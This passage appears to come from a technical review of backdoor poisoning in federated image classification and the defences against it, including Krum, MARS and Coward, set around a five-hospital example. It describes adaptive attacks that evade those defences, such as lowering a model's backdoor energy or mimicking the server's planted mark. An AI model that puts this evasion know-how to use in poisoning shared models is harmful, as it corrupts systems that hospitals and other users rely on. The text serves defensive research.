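| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Most of the rules work well against enlarged updates, but an attacker who only poisons data sends updates of ordinary size. Against the repeated attack, norm clipping made little difference and the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging. The server's step size, which *BackFed* set to 0.1 only for the rules that use one, may explain some of that gap. Krum did best, but it failed on CIFAR-10 when the attackers' enlarged updates lay close together and so looked typical. With five hospitals, it would also discard the training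 of four in every round. None of these four rules reduced the success rate of the optimised IBA pattern below 98%.

### Combining two kinds of defence

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, offer a theory of why each type of defence leaves an opening. They describe an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Robust combination rules and outlier detectors stop attacks whose deviation exceeds some threshold $\delta_1$. Removal methods, which briefly retrain the combined model on clean data, erase backdoors whose deviation is below another threshold $\delta_2$, because small changes are easy to undo. An attacker facing both defences needs a deviation between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$, and no such value exists if

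$$\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$$

Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences meet this condition. They have no proof, but they tested pairs against a deliberately powerful attacker, who knows the server's rule and sees every honest update before sending its own. Against norm clipping, this attacker scales its update exactly to the limit. Against Krum, it mixes the average malicious model $w_m$ with the average honest model $w_b$:

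$$w'_m = \alpha\, w_m + (1-\alpha)\, w_b$$

It simulates Krum on its own computer and searches for the largest $\alpha$ at which Krum still selects the mixture.

For removal, the server retrains the model on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data, and limits the size of each step so that the model doesn't collapse. The table shows how many of the 20 participants the attacker had to control to break each defence on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues appear to count a defence as broken when the attack's success rate passes 50%, and they tried at most eight attacker-controlled participants.

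| First defence | Attackers needed, first defence only | Attackers needed, with retraining | Success rate with retraining | Clean accuracy with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

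FLAME drops updates that point in unusual directions, clips the rest and adds noise. Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of updates most similar to the others by three measures of distance. When combined with retraining, FLAME, Multi-Metrics and Krum resisted eight attackers, also when the participants' data were unequal. Norm clipping and the median did not, so combining the two types of defence does not always work.

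The results are less reassuring for a hospital than the authors' word "undefeated" suggests. With Multi-Metrics, the trigger still worked on more than a third of the marked images. Clean accuracy for the three successful pairs was 5 to 10 points lower than for the undefended model under attack by eight participants, a loss the authors call minimal. The server also needs clean data, which *BackFed* assumes it doesn't have, although one trusted hospital could do the retraining on its own scans.

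### MARS: looking for over-sensitive neurons

Other defences try to identify the malicious participants and leave their updates out of the average. Two recent examples, MARS and Coward, require the server to examine each participant's model, so they don't work with secure aggregation.

MARS starts from the idea that a few neurons in a poisoned model react strongly to the trigger. Wan and colleagues call a neuron's average reaction its backdoor energy. The server can't measure it without the trigger and some data, so it uses an upper bound. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$,

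$$E_k \le L_k \cdot \Big(\prod_{i<l} L^{(i)}\Big) \cdot \text{average size of the change the trigger makes}$$

where $L_k$ is the neuron's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, and $L^{(i)}$ is the same quantity for an earlier layer. Everything after $L_k$ is equal for all neurons in the layer, so MARS uses $L_k$ alone, which the server can calculate from the model's parameters. This fits the toy model, where training on a faint mark produces a very large response to the pattern.

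The server then takes the highest 5% of values in each layer and joins them into one list per participant. It compares the lists using the Wasserstein distance, which for lists of equal length means sorting both and averaging the absolute differences. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with two poisoned models, [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [5, 5, 3, 2, 2], and an honest one, [1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The distance between the poisoned models is 0.4, and their distances from the honest one are 2.0 and 2.4. Ordinary Euclidean distance would put the first poisoned model closer to the honest one than to the other poisoned one, because it depends on which neurons have the high values.

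Finally, the server divides the participants into two groups by this distance. If the groups are less than 0.03 apart, it treats all participants as honest and keeps them. Otherwise it keeps the group with the lower energies.

In the main test, 20 of 100 participants were attackers, and every round had 4 attackers among its 20 participants. Against three attacks on CIFAR-10, all of which tamper with the updates, MARS detected every attacker and excluded no honest participant. Attack success fell from 94–100% to about 10%, roughly the target class's share of the images. Clean accuracy was 85.1% to 85.4%, compared with 85.3% when MARS ran without attackers, so the defence did not visibly reduce accuracy. MARS still detected every attacker when attackers made up 95% of the participants.

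An attacker who knows about MARS can defeat this version by training its model to have low backdoor energy. With a strong enough penalty on energy, the poisoned models had lower energy than the honest ones, so MARS kept the attackers and excluded at least 97.5% of the honest participants. The resulting model had 10% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. Wan and colleagues repaired this by keeping the larger group instead, which again detected every attacker but no longer protects against a majority of attackers. Fenaux and colleagues have since designed an attack that makes the poisoned list match the honest ones as closely as possible. It should also defeat the repaired version, but they did not run it.

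### Coward: planting a mark and checking who erases it

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) base *Coward* on an interaction between backdoors that they call the collision effect. When they trained a second backdoor with a different target class into a model, the first weakened much faster than under ordinary further training. The server therefore plants a harmless backdoor of its own and flags any participant whose training erases it as suspect.

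Before a round, the server takes 1,000 images unrelated to the task, such as handwritten characters when the task is to classify photos. It assigns each type of character to an arbitrary but fixed photo class. It then adds its own mark to 20% of the images and labels those as one chosen class, class 8 in the experiments. The default mark slightly warps the image, though lines, squares and noise also worked. The server trains the shared model on these labelled images for a few steps, with a penalty for moving far from its previous parameters.

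The participants receive this model and train it as usual. When a participant returns its model, the server runs the model on the marked characters and measures the share assigned to class 8. If the share is below 5%, the server leaves that participant's update out of the average.

The experiments had 100 participants, with ten in each round. The attack began at round 1,000 and lasted 200 rounds. One test is especially relevant to watermarks because a single attacker used a faint blended noise pattern and trained more gently than usual to avoid notice. Coward identified the attacker 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and handwritten characters, and wrongly excluded 1.9% to 3.6% of honest participants. FLAME detected 7.5% to 44.5% of the same attacks.

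False alarms rose when the participants' data were very unequal. With a visible trigger on CIFAR-10, Coward detected 99% of malicious updates but also excluded 9.6% of honest ones, or nearly one of the nine honest participants in each round. Participants with an unusual mix of classes are the most likely to lose the server's mark by accident, so Coward might often exclude a specialised hospital's update. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.4% to 90.8%, compared with about 92% for the best of the other defences. On CIFAR-100 the difference was about one point or less.

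An attacker can try to preserve the server's mark by guessing its class and training on a similar mark. When the attacker made a new guess every round, detection fell to 62.5%, but in the shared model the trigger worked on only 22.9% of images because the extra mark interfered with the attacker's own backdoor.

The collision depends on the two backdoors having different target classes. Li and colleagues explain that backdoors with the same target tend to reinforce each other. This could be a problem for the five hospitals, whose model has only two classes. If the server chose "clear" as the target for its own mark, the employee's logo might preserve the mark instead of erasing it. The server would have to choose "tumour" or alternate between the two. The experiments had at least ten classes, so they did not test a two-class model.

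*MARS* and *Coward* do not test each other's methods, and detection rates depend heavily on the set-up. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that excludes several outliers, detected every attacker on CIFAR-10 in two of three tests in *MARS* and none in the third. In *Coward*, it detected 5.5% of the attacks with the faint trigger. It detected 83% in *BackFed*, where the server knew how many attackers were present. The near-perfect results for MARS and Coward come from their own developers' tests, so a consortium should test either defence on its own set-up before relying on it.

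### Success rate and recovered accuracy

A defence can stop a model from assigning marked images to the target class without restoring the right answers. In the worked example with 10,000 test images, 9,000 of the marked images belong to classes other than the target. The poisoned model assigned 95% of these to the target class and classified 4.4% correctly. Suppose that after a defence, the model assigns 450 of the 9,000 to the target class, classifies 5,400 correctly and puts 3,150 in other wrong classes. The attack success rate has fallen to 5%, but the model still misclassifies 40% of these images.

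The defence effectiveness rate, a common rating in *BackdoorBench*, does not measure whether the defended model classifies marked images correctly. It equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + S - C)$, where $S$ is the fall in attack success rate and $C$ is the fall in clean accuracy. If either rises instead, its fall counts as zero. If clean accuracy stays the same, the defence in the example scores 0.95 out of 1. *BackdoorBench* added a second rating that replaces the fall in attack success with the rise in accuracy on marked images, and the same defence scores 0.78 on it.

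*Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a poisoned model recovers when its internal features are corrected as it runs, without changing the model itself. The method uses 100 pairs of marked and unmarked images to calculate the average shift that a known trigger causes in one layer, then subtracts that shift when the model processes a marked image. In the worst case, a traffic-sign model with a trigger that varies from image to image, the corrected model classified 84.1% of marked signs correctly, against 97.51% of clean ones. In more than half of the cases, the recovered accuracy was within one percentage point of clean accuracy. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the errors still went to the target class, so a tester also needs the rate at which marked images are assigned to that class.

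Across its defences, *BackdoorBench* found that the share of marked images that models put in neither the correct class nor the target class was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew with the number of classes, up to Tiny ImageNet with 200. It concludes that recovery is harder with more classes. Part of this pattern arises because the Tiny ImageNet model gets 42% of unmarked images wrong anyway. But errors on unmarked images can't explain the result for traffic signs, where the share was larger than on CIFAR-10 even though clean accuracy was higher. *BackdoorBench* also found that most defences rated poorly against blended triggers on all four datasets, while most defences easily removed small patches.

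A defence's effect on clean accuracy needs the same care. Xu and colleagues ran eight defences on poisoned models and on their twins. Seven lowered the twins' accuracy, by between 0.13 points for simple retraining on clean data and 5.70 points for I-BAU. That loss has nothing to do with removing a backdoor. The eighth, ABL, ruined 41 of 50 twins across a wider set of attacks, and a ruined model can easily have a low attack success rate.

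The opposite error is also possible. On twins whose learning rate never fell, defences based on retraining raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points, because they completed the unfinished training. With the normal schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers in full and found two whose claims that a defence caused no loss of accuracy depended on models with unfinished training. The loss also depends on the amount of clean data. Fine-pruning, which removes inactive neurons and then retrains the model, lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. A tester should therefore apply the defence to both the attacked model and its twin, then repeat every measurement on marked and unmarked images.

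### Repairing one shortcut can expose another

If a test shows that a model relies on a watermark, the developer can retrain it on images where the watermark no longer predicts the label. Alavi tested this on a model that had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photos of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and a faint "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark matched the type of bird 90% of the time. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five seeds, when the background, the watermark or both pointed to the wrong answer.

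| Training | Misleading background | Misleading watermark | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Watermark randomised | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Background randomised | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Both randomised | – | – | 98.2% |

Randomising the watermark made misleading backgrounds more harmful, lowering accuracy on photos with those backgrounds by 5.7 points. Someone who tested only these photos would think the repair had damaged the model, even though accuracy on the worst group rose by 19 points.

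Alavi's explanation uses the clue weights from the toy model of shortcuts, which are 2.9 for the background and 2.2 for the watermark. Suppose the bird contributes 2.5 in a difficult photo. With a misleading background and a helpful watermark, the total is 2.5 − 2.9 + 2.2 = 1.8, and the answer is right. After the repair, the watermark contributes nothing, so the total is −0.4 and the answer is wrong. The background's weight hasn't changed in the toy model, which depends more on the background only in the sense that the watermark no longer counteracts it.

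The remedy is to randomise enough shortcuts that the object outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. Alavi's procedure, Peel, starts with a list of possible edits, such as changing the background or adding and removing a watermark. It measures how much each edit changes the model's scores and compares this with the effect of irrelevant edits, such as mirroring the photo. A person or another model then checks a sample of the edited images, because training on an edit that damages the object teaches the model the wrong label. Peel retrains the model on images with the approved edits and repeats the search until no edit has more effect than the irrelevant ones. It reached 98.2% on the worst group, but only 85.6% without the check, which had rejected an edit that pasted in the wrong type of bird.

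Peel compares scores because counting changed answers can miss a shortcut. In another experiment, with eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the answer because the other seven still pointed to the original one. A test based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the test based on scores found all eight. Similarly, a tester who adds a logo to scans and counts changed answers could miss the logo's effect if the scans also carry a hospital's name and a date.

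The 98.2% also depends on exact edits, which were possible because Alavi had assembled the photos from separate parts. When software proposed the edits from the model's mistakes and an image generator carried them out, accuracy on the worst group was 78.9%. Searching a model's mistakes for shortcuts is unlikely to expose a deliberate backdoor, because the trigger doesn't appear in ordinary held-out scans and so causes no mistakes there. If the hospitals know the logo, they can add it equally often to correctly labelled tumour scans and clear scans, which would weaken its link with "clear".
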